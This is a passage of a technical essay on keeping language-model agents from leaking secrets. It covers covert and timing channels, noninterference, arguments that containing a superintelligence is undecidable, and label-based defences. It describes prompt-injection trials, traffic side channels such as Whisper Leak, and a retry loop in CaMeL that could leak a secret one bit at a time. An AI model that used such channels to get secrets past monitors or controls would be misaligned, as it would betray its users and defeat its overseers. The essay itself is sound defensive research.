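Later engineers built systems that control the timings a program can observe. In StopWatch, a design for cloud computing by Reiter and colleagues, the operator runs three copies of each customer's virtual machine instead of one, and places each copy beside a different set of neighbours. The system combines the timing of events at all three copies to set the timings that each copy, or an outside observer, sees. The timings anyone observes could therefore have occurred without any particular neighbour.

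### Slowing a channel that cannot be closed

Lampson's cheaper alternative was to leave the channel open and limit its capacity. For a channel whose uses take different amounts of time, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity per unit of time as

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T).

H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol before it arrives, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards because of noise. E(T) is the average time a symbol takes, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the sender could choose how often to use each symbol. If each symbol carries one bit without noise and takes a hundredth of a second, the capacity is 100 bits per second.

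Defenders can therefore add delay, which raises E(T), or noise, which raises H(X|Y). Millen describes a system that can add a chosen number of milliseconds to every request a program makes to the operating system. He also describes "fuzzy time", which adds small random errors to the system's clock.

Either measure can also slow down honest users. Moskowitz and Kang model this in a database where 15 users must all approve an update. A dishonest user can signal by vetoing, so the system could add random vetoes to obscure the signal. If each user's vote becomes a random veto 20% of the time, the channel's capacity in their model falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.03 bits, but an honest update then takes 28 attempts on average.

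### The 1985 limits and a 256-bit key

The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and a system that leaks information that fast should hardly be called secure. The chapter treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, given the drawbacks of slowing them further. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

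The time a leak takes is the number of bits divided by the rate. A 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds at 1 bit per second and 2.56 seconds at 100 bits per second. The table includes a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) for comparison.

| Rate (bits per second) | Place in the 1985 guidance | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | High above this rate | 2.56 seconds | About 22 hours |
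| 1 | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 93 days |
| 0.1 | Use should be recordable above this rate | 42 minutes 40 seconds | About 2.5 years |

These limits give some protection to a large file but almost none to a key, and anyone who has the key can read whatever it encrypts. Millen raised the same objection about the 512-bit keys of his day. According to the Purdue slides, the military required cryptographic components in hardware to stop hidden malicious programs from leaking keys through covert channels.

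Proctor and Neumann argued against tolerating slow covert channels, because noise and delay only make a spy wait. In one of their examples, a channel carries one bit every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. If the sender keeps repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, the spy can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. Proctor and Neumann would accept a slow channel mainly where the secret expires before it can get out, or where its loss has a known price.

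### "Here to stay?"

Moskowitz and Kang argue that many practical high-security systems can never be entirely free of covert channels, because reliable systems need acknowledgements. In their payroll example, a secret program calculates pay from a less secret record of hours worked, and the hours must not be reset to zero until the program has read them. The obvious solution is for the program to report when it has finished, but it can choose when to report, so the timing can carry a signal.

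A design without the report closes this channel by keeping old versions of the hours for the secret program to read later. But storage is finite, so the system must eventually delete old versions, and it cannot check whether the secret program has read them. If the request to calculate the pay gets lost, the less secret side is not notified and resets the hours anyway. Closing the channel this way therefore risks paying people wrongly.

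Moskowitz and Kang also showed that capacity can be a misleading measure. In their example, a channel takes one unit of time to send the first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its long-run rate falls towards zero, so its capacity per unit of time is zero by the standard definition. Yet it can send four bits without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units. They proposed a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. An agent that handles passwords needs this kind of limit more than a limit on the average rate.

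Proctor and Neumann thought that designers could avoid covert channels by giving each level of secrecy its own processor and sharing only specially built disks and network connections. Millen notes that nobody built the system. He and they disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Proctor and Neumann also considered a shared general-purpose processor either impractical or insecure. The difficulty remains in newer hardware. Wrisley and colleagues (2025) describe how the cores of a single processor interfere with one another enough to create timing channels.

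### What encrypted traffic gives away

Programs on separate machines may still share a network. Encryption hides a message's contents from an observer, but not its approximate size or when it was sent. Language-model services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so the sizes and timing of the pieces partly reflect the text. Engineers call such a signal a side channel when nobody intends it.

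In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to guess the topic of a conversation, though not its words, from the encrypted traffic of 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers could pick out 5–20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic without a false alarm. The researchers found that padding the pieces of a streamed answer to random lengths, sending several pieces together, and inserting dummy traffic each made the classifiers less accurate, but none gave complete protection. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random amounts of filler to streamed answers, which is the old remedy of adding noise. Full masking in Lampson's sense would require sending pieces of equal size at fixed intervals for a fixed length of time, so short answers would take as long as the longest.

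### What agents still share

Running each agent on its own machine removes the shared memory, processor and disk, and so removes the kind of channel that Mullen demonstrated. Any service the agents share restores some sharing, as OpenAI's package service did in 2026, even if the agents cannot read one another's files there. If two agents draw on the same request limit, one can use it up and the other can notice, just as programs once could with a disk quota. An operator can give each agent a fixed allowance and its own copy of the service, but this leaves some capacity idle. Proctor and Neumann saw another drawback in complete separation, since the separated systems can no longer coordinate automatically, and coordination is often the reason for running several agents.

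How much a covert channel matters depends on who could receive the signal. According to Millen, a spy needs a malicious program that finds and encodes the secret, and a second program running at the same time to receive it, all without setting off alarms. When someone at a workshop asked whether anyone had really tried this, the security expert Bob Morris answered "Yes." Agents that share services with other agents may have such a receiver close by. The stranger who emails Nora's assistant probably has none, but email gives him an easier route. A single hundred-word email can carry 1,000 bits, which would take almost 17 minutes to send over a covert channel at 1 bit per second.

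## Noninterference as the strict definition of no leak

Engineers who searched for covert channels had to list them one at a time, and could never be sure the list was complete. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) avoids the need for a list by defining security in terms of what the outsider sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a secret gets out through a file, a bill or the position of a disk arm.

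### The definition in symbols

Goguen and Meseguer modelled a computer as a machine that receives commands from its users one after another. Let w be the full sequence of commands, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from the secret group deleted. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. The secret group does not interfere with the outsiders if

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

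for every sequence w and every outsider u. Each outsider sees exactly what he would have seen if the secret group had never touched the machine.

It follows that two sequences with the same public commands must look the same to an outsider, because they become identical once the secret commands are deleted. For a program that reads some data and produces output, this gives the form that most later work uses:

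O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

Here p is the public input, s and s′ are two possible values of the secret, and O(p, s) is everything an outsider can observe when the program runs on p and s. The equation means that the outsider must see the same thing in any two runs with the same public input, even if the secrets differ. Noninterference fails if even one pair of secrets breaks the equation.

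Take two versions of Nora's inbox that differ in one line. In one version, the accountant's note says that the firm will run out of cash in March. In the other, it says that the firm has enough cash for the year. Everything else is identical, including Tom's question about his delivery date. The line is the secret, the rest of the inbox is p, and O is whatever reaches Tom. (Tom can't read the rest of the inbox either, but this comparison holds it fixed to test the one line.) Three assistants might answer him as follows:

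| Assistant | Reply if cash is short | Reply if there is enough cash | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Your order arrives on Tuesday. | Your order arrives on Tuesday. | Holds for this pair |
| B | Your order arrives on Tuesday. Could you pay early? | Your order arrives on Tuesday. | Fails |
| C | It arrives on Tuesday. | Your order arrives on Tuesday. | Fails |

Assistant C never mentions money, and Tom probably wouldn't notice anything. But anyone who knew C's habits could work out the accountant's line from its wording, so the definition counts this as a leak.

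The result also depends on what O includes. If O includes the time Tom sees the reply arrive, a delay that depends on the note also breaks the equation, so the definition covers the timing channels of the previous section. Many analysts leave timing out to make the property easier to achieve. For example, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares the values a program publishes and their order, but not when they appear, so a program can satisfy that version and still leak through its timing.

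### The integrity version

The same equation can define integrity. Let s be text that an untrusted person wrote, and let O be the outputs that somebody will rely on. If changing the text never changes those outputs, its author cannot steer them. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, if the commands for writing to a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use those commands to change what that user reads from it.

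We can test the integrity of Nora's assistant by comparing two inboxes that differ only in the stranger's enquiry. In one, he asks about prices, and in the other he tells the assistant to forward the accountant's note. If the assistant sends different emails in the two cases, the stranger has influenced its actions. The summary on Nora's screen should differ, because she wants to know what the stranger wrote. This doesn't violate noninterference if she treats that part of the summary as untrusted.

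### Random systems

A language model usually picks its words at random from a set of likely ones, so the same inbox can produce different replies. Comparing one reply with another is then no longer a fair test. The version for random systems compares the probabilities of each possible observation o:

Pr[O = o | p, s] = Pr[O = o | p, s′] for every o, p, s and s′.

Suppose the assistant opens with "Hi Tom" 70% of the time and "Hello Tom" 30% of the time when cash is short. If the percentages are the same when there is enough cash, the greeting reveals nothing about the note. If they are 60% and 40% instead, each greeting is weak evidence about the note.

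A more lenient definition requires only that the same outputs be possible whatever the secret is. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows the flaw with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The system passes because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. But a programmer could build a version that always outputs the secret and still does only what the original permits. Comparing probabilities also shows that the original system leaks if it chooses among its three options with equal probability, because its output then matches the secret two times out of three.

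*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a probabilistic version of noninterference for agents. The paper defines a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and the theorem covers every program in it, including agents that run code the model has written. The language treats a model's response as secret if the conversation that produced it contained anything secret. The guarantee holds because the labels follow the response and the program can use them to stop a secret response from reaching an outsider, so it doesn't depend on the model ignoring what it has read.

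The theorem allows the secret to affect whether the program finishes, an exception that is common in this field. Garby and colleagues also limit how much this can reveal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two output distributions differ by at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If an assistant always finishes when there is enough cash but gets stuck 10% of the time when cash is short, the difference is at most 0.05. Repetition can still add up to a serious leak. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, had a retry loop outside the part that tracked secrets, and a program could use that loop to release a whole secret one bit at a time.

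### Why logs cannot certify confinement

Many security rules apply to each run separately. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A reviewer with a complete log of one run can tell whether that run obeyed the rule. Such rules are called trace properties, where a trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run.

Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another run. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements, which apply to the whole set of possible runs, hyperproperties.

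All three assistants in the table send Tom the same reply when the firm has enough cash, so a log of that run is the same for the assistant that keeps the secret and the two that leak it. Better logging would not help, because telling them apart requires evidence from a run that did not happen.

Testers can prove a leak by comparing logs from more runs. If the assistant does not choose at random, two finished runs with the same public input and different visible outputs are enough. If it does, testers need many runs on each version of the inbox to compare how often each output appears. But matching outputs support noninterference only for the secrets tested, and the assistant might react to a line that nobody thought to test.

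A proof can cover all secrets at once. In a method that Clarkson and Schneider describe, the analyst combines two copies of a program, gives both the same public input, lets their secrets differ, and proves that their visible outputs always match. Standard methods can handle this requirement because it applies to single runs of the combined program, rather than to pairs of runs of the original. The analyst must still reason about the code, and logs cannot replace that reasoning.

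Another way to get the guarantee is to enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs. Suppose a monitor blocks every outgoing message once the assistant has opened the accountant's note. Messages sent before that point cannot depend on the note, and none get through afterwards, so noninterference holds, leaving aside timing and other covert channels. It holds because the monitor would block messages in every possible run, which a log of one run cannot establish. The drawback is that Nora's assistant can no longer answer Tom after it has summarised her inbox.

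### From a useful answer to a leak

Blocking all output is acceptable only if nobody outside needs an answer. The central argument against confining useful agents runs as follows:

1. The task needs an answer that depends on the secret.
2. A person not cleared for the secret reads the answer.
3. Therefore noninterference fails.

The first premise means that for some public input p, two secrets s and s′ have different correct answers. An agent that does the task properly gives those different answers, and by the second premise they are part of what an outsider observes. So O(p, s) and O(p, s′) differ, which the definition forbids.

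An agent that sometimes makes mistakes still violates noninterference if it answers correctly more than half the time for each secret. The correct answer for s then has a probability above one half when the secret is s, and below one half when it is s′. The two distributions differ, so the probabilistic version of noninterference fails as well. A useful agent can satisfy noninterference only on a task for which one of the premises is false.

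A password checker satisfies both premises. A stranger types a guess, and the program answers yes or no. If the guess is 1234, the answer is yes when the password is 1234 and no when it is 5678. The guess is the same in both runs, so only the secret password can explain the difference. A checker that always answered no would satisfy noninterference, but nobody could log in.

Few people would call an ordinary password checker insecure for this reason. With 10,000 possible codes, a wrong guess rules out only one of them. The checker still violates noninterference, just as a program that prints the code would, because the equation either holds or fails. To decide whether a small leak is tolerable, we have to measure its size.

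**An average salary** also satisfies both premises. Suppose five employees earn 40,000, 45,000, 50,000, 55,000 and 60,000 dollars, and the firm publishes the average, 50,000. If the highest salary rises to 65,000, the average becomes 51,000. Some changes don't affect the average, such as a raise for one employee and an equal cut for another, but the definition must hold for every pair of payrolls. An outsider who knows four of the salaries can calculate the fifth exactly.

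The firm may reply that it chose to publish the average, so the figure is not a leak. That policy is reasonable but weaker than noninterference, because it allows the output to depend on the payroll in one chosen way. Goguen and Meseguer's policy language allows deliberate releases, but their approach does not address what a reader can infer from information he was authorised to have. It would therefore not protect the fifth salary once the firm had authorised the average.

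**An answer that only the owner reads** satisfies the first premise but not the second. Suppose that Nora's assistant summarises her inbox, shows her the result and sends nothing. The summary says that cash is short in one run and that there is enough in the other. But O contains only what outsiders observe, and they observe nothing in either run:

O(p, s) = nothing = O(p, s′).

This is true for every possible note, so the definition is fully met however detailed the summary is. Goguen and Meseguer call users in Nora's position invisible, because they can see what other users do but other users can't see what they do.

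The result depends on who counts as an outsider and what leaves the system. Nora must still trust the company that runs the model. Displaying the summary must not send anything out, and outsiders must not be able to time the work. If Nora reads the summary and tells Tom about the cash shortage, he learns the secret outside the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may get information this way and do not try to model it.

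Being the only reader does not protect Nora from the stranger, because a useful summary of his enquiry has to depend on what he wrote. If she relies on the summary as though no outsider had influenced it, the integrity version of noninterference fails by the same reasoning.

The reply to Tom is a different kind of exception. The correct delivery date does not depend on the firm's cash, so the first premise is false here, and a reply like Assistant A's can be useful without revealing anything about the note. But an agent may fail to give such a reply even when it could, as Assistant C does. *GIF* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how information flows through language models, describes noninterference as too strong a target for agents because any token (a word or part of a word) may weakly affect any later one.

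The argument therefore identifies tasks for which noninterference is impossible, but it does not show that noninterference will hold for the rest. For the reply to Tom, the most direct solution is to use a model that never reads the note.

### Is containment undecidable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use a different approach to argue for a broader conclusion, that nobody can write a program that reliably contains a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as stopping a program if it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This is closer to limiting an agent's actions than to preventing it from leaking secrets.

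Their proof starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to theirs:

1. Suppose that a checker, Harm(R, D), always finishes and correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm people.
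2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and never reaches the harmful act if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

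To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program whatever as part of its own work.

The same difficulty arises when the harmful act is publishing a secret, because a checker would again have to know whether T stops. Pérez-Acle proves that secrets are in one respect harder to check than forbidden actions. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it. To detect a leaked secret, an observer has to compare two runs. Runs that match so far may differ later, and if one has published something that the other has not, the other may only be slow. No method of gathering finite evidence will eventually confirm every safe program, and none will eventually confirm every leaky one.

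*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the theorem concerns a checker for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to understand particular ones. Engineers can write a program so that its behaviour is easy to prove, and could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can check every AI model, and concludes that developers should build guarantees into the system's architecture, including one that the system always halts.

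A checker also doesn't have to be right about every program, because it can refuse any program it cannot prove safe. For example, it could admit a program only if the secret s plays no part in computing the program's public output or in deciding what it does next. The checker would then refuse a program that publishes s − s, although the result is always 0 and reveals nothing. It would admit no leaky program, provided the rule covers everything the outsider can observe. Checking the rule requires only reading the code, so the halting problem doesn't prevent it. Typing rules, which a computer can check before a program runs, are a more refined form of this idea.

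Pérez-Acle gives this reply a precise form. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program, so the gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every one. He also shows that no such list can be complete, because any sound rulebook n bits long leaves out some safe program of roughly the same length. But in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that this limit mainly affects programs designed to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general.

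Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but think that a superintelligence built to deal with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds the problem of systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that a verifier may certify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can always determine whether the next version will still be safe. A checker could examine each new version before it runs and refuse any it cannot prove safe. This might bring a self-improving system to a halt, but it would not let an unsafe version through. The disagreement is therefore about how many useful programs a safe checker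 would have to refuse, which the undecidability proof does not determine.

A monitor can sometimes contain a program without predicting what it will do. The program in the proof does no harm before the harmful act, so a monitor that blocks that act contains the program without knowing whether T will ever stop. This works because the proof assumes the harmful act is a single explicit operation, which a monitor could recognise. Assistant C's reply to Tom contains no such operation, since "It arrives on Tuesday" looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the assistant would have written if the firm had enough cash.

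## Type systems that prove a program does not leak

A checker can enforce noninterference by analyzing a program before it runs and rejecting it unless the code keeps secrets out of the public output. This requires specifying which data is secret, where each piece may go, and how to classify a result computed from several pieces. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the scheme that later checkers build on.

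### Labels and joins

Denning gives every file, variable and user a label and defines which labels may flow into which others. One of her examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Without the criminal records, it has four labels:

```
       medical + financial
          /          \
     medical      financial
          \          /
            public
```

Data may stay at its own label or move upwards along the lines. Medical data may go into a file labelled "medical" or "medical + financial", but not into one labelled "financial" or "public".

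When a program combines two pieces of data, the result's label is the join of their labels, the lowest label that both may flow into. The usual symbol for join is ⊔. For example, medical ⊔ financial = medical + financial, and public ⊔ medical = medical. A lattice is an order in which any two labels have a join and a highest label below both.

Denning argued that the join follows from what information flow means. Suppose a program could write a + b to a file but not a alone. It could set b to zero and write a anyway, so the sum needs a label at least as high as those of a and b. The sum does not need a label higher than their join, because a program that may write a and b separately to the same file could combine them there.

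The sets of permitted readers in Nora's inbox form the same diamond, with public data at the bottom, the accountant's note and Tom's question at the sides, and data only Nora may read at the top. The join of two labels is the set of readers they share. Integrity labels work the same way, with "trusted" below "untrusted", so trusted data may flow into an untrusted file but not the reverse.

### Explicit and implicit flows

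Let `cash` be a secret variable that is 1 if Nora's firm is short of cash and 0 otherwise. Let `reply` be a public variable holding the number of the standard reply that Tom will get. An explicit flow copies the secret:

```
copy := cash
reply := copy
```

An implicit flow reveals the secret through the action that the program takes:

```
reply := 2
if cash = 1 then reply := 1
```

These two lines of code describe Assistant C if reply 1 is "It arrives on Tuesday" and reply 2 is "Your order arrives on Tuesday". They leak `cash` without copying it. Denning pointed out that information flows even when the program skips the assignment. Here, skipping it leaves the reply at 2, which shows that cash is not short.

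### The rules for assignment and branching

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) turned the lattice into a check that a compiler could make, and named the confinement problem as an important application. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) rewrote that check as a type system and proved that it works. A type system is a set of rules for classifying the parts of a program and rejecting combinations that do not fit. An ordinary one might stop a programmer from adding a number to a name, whereas this one uses labels as its types.

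Two labels are enough to show the rules: L for public and H for secret, with L ≤ H. An expression takes the join of the labels of its variables, and a constant such as 2 is public. The checker also keeps a label called pc, for "program counter", which is the join of the labels of all the conditions that decide whether the current line runs. It starts at L. The two rules below use the notation of Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, who adapted them from the 1996 system:

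- **Assignment:** `x := e` passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x).
- **Branching:** `if e then A else B` passes if A and B both pass with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(e).

The assignment rule uses label(e) to catch explicit flows and pc to catch implicit ones. The branching rule includes the condition's label in pc when checking both branches. Volpano and colleagues caught implicit flows without a pc by requiring both branches under a secret condition to assign only to secret variables.

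The following program passes if `memo` is secret:

```
reply := 2
if cash = 1 then memo := 1 else memo := 0
```

The first line puts a public constant into a public variable. In the second line, the condition raises pc to H, but `memo` is also labelled H, so both assignments pass.

The checker rejects Assistant C's program at its second line, before the program runs and regardless of the state of the firm's finances. The condition raises pc to H, but `reply` is labelled L, and H ≤ L is false.

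The checker also refuses this harmless program:

```
if cash = 1 then reply := 2 else reply := 2
```

Tom gets the same reply either way, so nothing leaks. But the rules compare only the labels, not the values, and the labels are the same as in Assistant C's program, so they reject this program too. A programmer can get the code accepted by writing `reply := 2` without the condition. Other rejections are harder to fix. Better rules can reduce their number, but no sound set of rules accepts every safe program.

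### What the soundness theorem covers

Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes the type check satisfies a form of noninterference. For any label τ, if two runs of the program start with the same values in all variables labelled τ or lower, and both runs finish, those variables also have the same values at the end. When τ is L, this means the secrets cannot affect the final public values.

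The proof considers each kind of statement separately. An assignment to a public variable can read only public variables, which are the same in both runs, so both runs store the same value. Both runs take the same branch at a public condition. They may take different branches at a secret condition, but neither branch can assign to a public variable that existed before the branch. The same proof gives the integrity version if "trusted" replaces "public" and "untrusted" replaces "secret".

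Earlier soundness proofs attached a label to every value at run time and showed that the checker agreed with those labels. Volpano and colleagues objected that this left open whether the labels were correct. Their proof uses an ordinary description of how programs run, without labels, so the theorem concerns what the program computes.

The theorem compares the final values of two runs, so it does not cover how long a program takes to produce them. It does not apply if either run fails to finish. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that published attacks through timing and termination work in practice. The proof also models memory as a table that always returns the value last stored, which leaves out hardware faults.

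Two additions to the programming language also break the theorem. The first lets a program store a random number in a public variable. Two runs can then end differently even though nothing has leaked, so a program that samples from a language model needs the probabilistic definition instead. The second lets a programmer override a label by declaring untrusted data trusted. Volpano and colleagues found it "quite difficult" to say what the check still guarantees when this is allowed.

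### Programs that print as they run

Askarov and colleagues showed that the gap over termination can leak a whole secret when a program produces output as it runs. Programmers had often tolerated the gap because whether a program finishes is a yes-or-no fact, which seemed to leak at most one bit per run. But each output can be public and pass the check while the secret determines when the program crashes or enters an endless loop. An observer can then learn the secret by counting the outputs before that point. Three established checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accepted such programs.

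Askarov and colleagues also proved that this leak is slow. In a program that passes, the secret cannot change the value of the next output, only whether there is one. An observer who waits for up to t outputs can therefore see at most t + 1 different results: the program stops after some number of outputs from 0 to t − 1, or it reaches t. If the secret is N bits long and every value is equally likely, the observer's chance of guessing it is at most

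(t + 1) / 2^N,

compared with 1 / 2^N for a blind guess. After a million outputs, the chance of guessing a 32-bit secret is still only about 1 in 4,300. To be sure of learning the secret, the observer must be prepared to wait for at least 2^N − 1 outputs, which is no better than trying every value in turn.

But computers can produce outputs quickly. In a test on a 3 GHz processor, Askarov and colleagues extracted a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds. They estimated that, at that rate, extracting a credit card number of about 50 bits would take 18.5 days, and extracting a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

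This leak therefore threatens short secrets but not long random keys. Leaking a four-digit code takes at most about 10,000 outputs. Leaking a yes-or-no secret, such as whether Nora's firm is short of cash, takes only one. If the assistant gets stuck only when cash is short, Tom can learn of the shortage from the missing reply. A checker could prevent this leak by forbidding loops that depend on secrets, but Askarov and colleagues considered this "draconian" because it would rule out too many useful programs.

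### Which parts of an agent a checker can certify

A type checker can verify that the harness never puts the accountant's note into a particular model call, or that it passes on a tool's result with the right label. It can also verify the wrappers, the small pieces of code through which an agent uses its tools. A wrapper for sending mail could require that every recipient be permitted to read the text. However, the check assumes that the tool's description is accurate, and it doesn't cover what the mail provider does with a message.

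Code that the agent writes is harder to check in advance because it does not exist until the agent is running. Garby and colleagues give this as a reason for tracking labels at run time. Kim and colleagues do the same for shell commands, whose effects they consider impossible to predict reliably. But if the agent writes in a suitable language, a compiler can check each program before it runs.

These type systems do not provide a useful type for the model itself. A language model computes each word from its whole context, using the same sequence of arithmetic operations whatever the text is about, so the rule for expressions gives the output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. To justify a lower label, a checker would have to prove that a given passage cannot affect a given output. Whether the passage can affect the output depends on the billions of numbers set during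 training, but the typing rules are based only on which values enter a calculation. Training can make a passage's influence very small, but the rules allow a lower label only if there is no influence at all.

The label on the model's output is sound but often too strict to be useful. Once Nora's assistant has read her whole inbox, the checker would block it from sending Tom even a delivery date. If the harness instead makes a separate call containing only Tom's question and delivery details he is allowed to see, the answer can go to him. The type system then certifies what went into the call, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

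### Agents that write typed code

Some researchers use types with language models for other purposes. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) uses the programming language Scala to reduce vulnerabilities in software that a model writes for others to run. *AgentArmor* (2025) applies a type checker to a graph of what an agent has done, instead of to its code.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala to confine the agent. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To use a file or a network connection, the code needs a capability, which is a value that gives permission for that action. A function's type records which capabilities it can use. A function with no capabilities is called pure. It can compute a result but cannot write a file, contact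 a server or print.

TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only with a pure function, and the result stays wrapped. The code could count the words in the accountant's note, for example, but the compiler would reject a program that copied the note into an ordinary file. When the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. If a language model must process the secret, the code can pass it to a second model that the user trusts, whose answer also stays wrapped. Nora could therefore get a summary of the note without trusting the company that runs the agent's main model.

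Odersky and colleagues tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, on a software project containing passwords and confidential documents. Each model faced 131 trials. In 120 of them, an ordinary task was combined with a prompt injection, and in the other 11 a user asked for secrets openly or under a pretext. No secret appeared in either agent's output with the wrapper. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper, Claude 99.2% compared with 83.3% without it, and MiniMax 90.0% compared with 88.3%.

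Agents that wrote typed code also lost little performance on general benchmarks. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed code than with ordinary tool calls. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

Like the 1996 theorem, TACIT does not cover leaks through timing or termination, and its static guarantee does not extend to outside programs that the agent starts. Its foundations are also less complete than the theorem's. The core of Scala's capability tracking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further proof is needed to show that their restricted version of Scala provides the promised safety.

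*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, lets the model write parts of the agent's own control loop. When the running program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program. If any line fails, none of the code runs, so a rejected attempt cannot leave a task half done. The checker was right in all of roughly 400 test cases, and on a research benchmark it rejected 8.6% of the model's code.

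LACUNA's agents did less well on τ²-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.0% using ordinary tool calling. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe LACUNA's result as on par with ordinary tool calling. In the AgentDojo tests, 7 of 949 injections succeeded against one model and 1 of 949 against another. Zhao and colleagues explain that the checker limits an agent to the permissions its developer grants, but cannot stop an attacker from getting the agent to misuse a permission that the task needs. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends Scala's checker so that developers can set these permissions more precisely, for instance by restricting a whole kind of capability at once.

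Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a similar system, ELBA, in Haskell. One of their examples guarantees the integrity of bibliographies that an agent compiles from a trusted database. Only the function that fetches an entry from the database can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes the bibliography accepts only values of that type. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but the compiler rejects any program that adds an invented one.

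ELBA's type check only ensures confidentiality in combination with LIO, an existing Haskell library that the check forces the agent's code to use. LIO checks the labels while the program runs, so the model can read some data, decide what to do next and write more code. The label rises as the model reads.

Zhou and colleagues first ran 105 standard attacks from AgentDojo against each of four recent models, and every attack failed even without the label policies. They then simulated the worst case by making any part of the agent that read an attacker's text obey it. In 735 such trials per model, the agents with label policies resisted every injection, while those without them resisted between 425 and 621. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such strict checks as a filter, so that people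 need to approve only the actions that the checker cannot show to be safe.

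## Taint tracking in language-model agents

A type checker needs a program to check, but many agents choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the previous one. Taint tracking instead labels data while the agent runs. Whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, and ordinary software outside the model checks those labels before carrying out a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way.

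### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the set of people who may read it). Small wrappers around the tools attach these labels. A mailbox wrapper, for example, can mark the body of an email as untrusted and list its sender and recipients as the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this list is only inferred, since someone may have shared the email more widely. FIDES treats the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted and, by default, as public.

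Each turn of the agent's loop then goes as follows:

1. The model reads its context and writes a response. FIDES gives the response the join of the labels on everything in the context, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. A single untrusted message makes the response untrusted, and only people who may read every message may read it.
2. If the response asks for a tool call, FIDES compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. It carries out the call only if they satisfy the policy.
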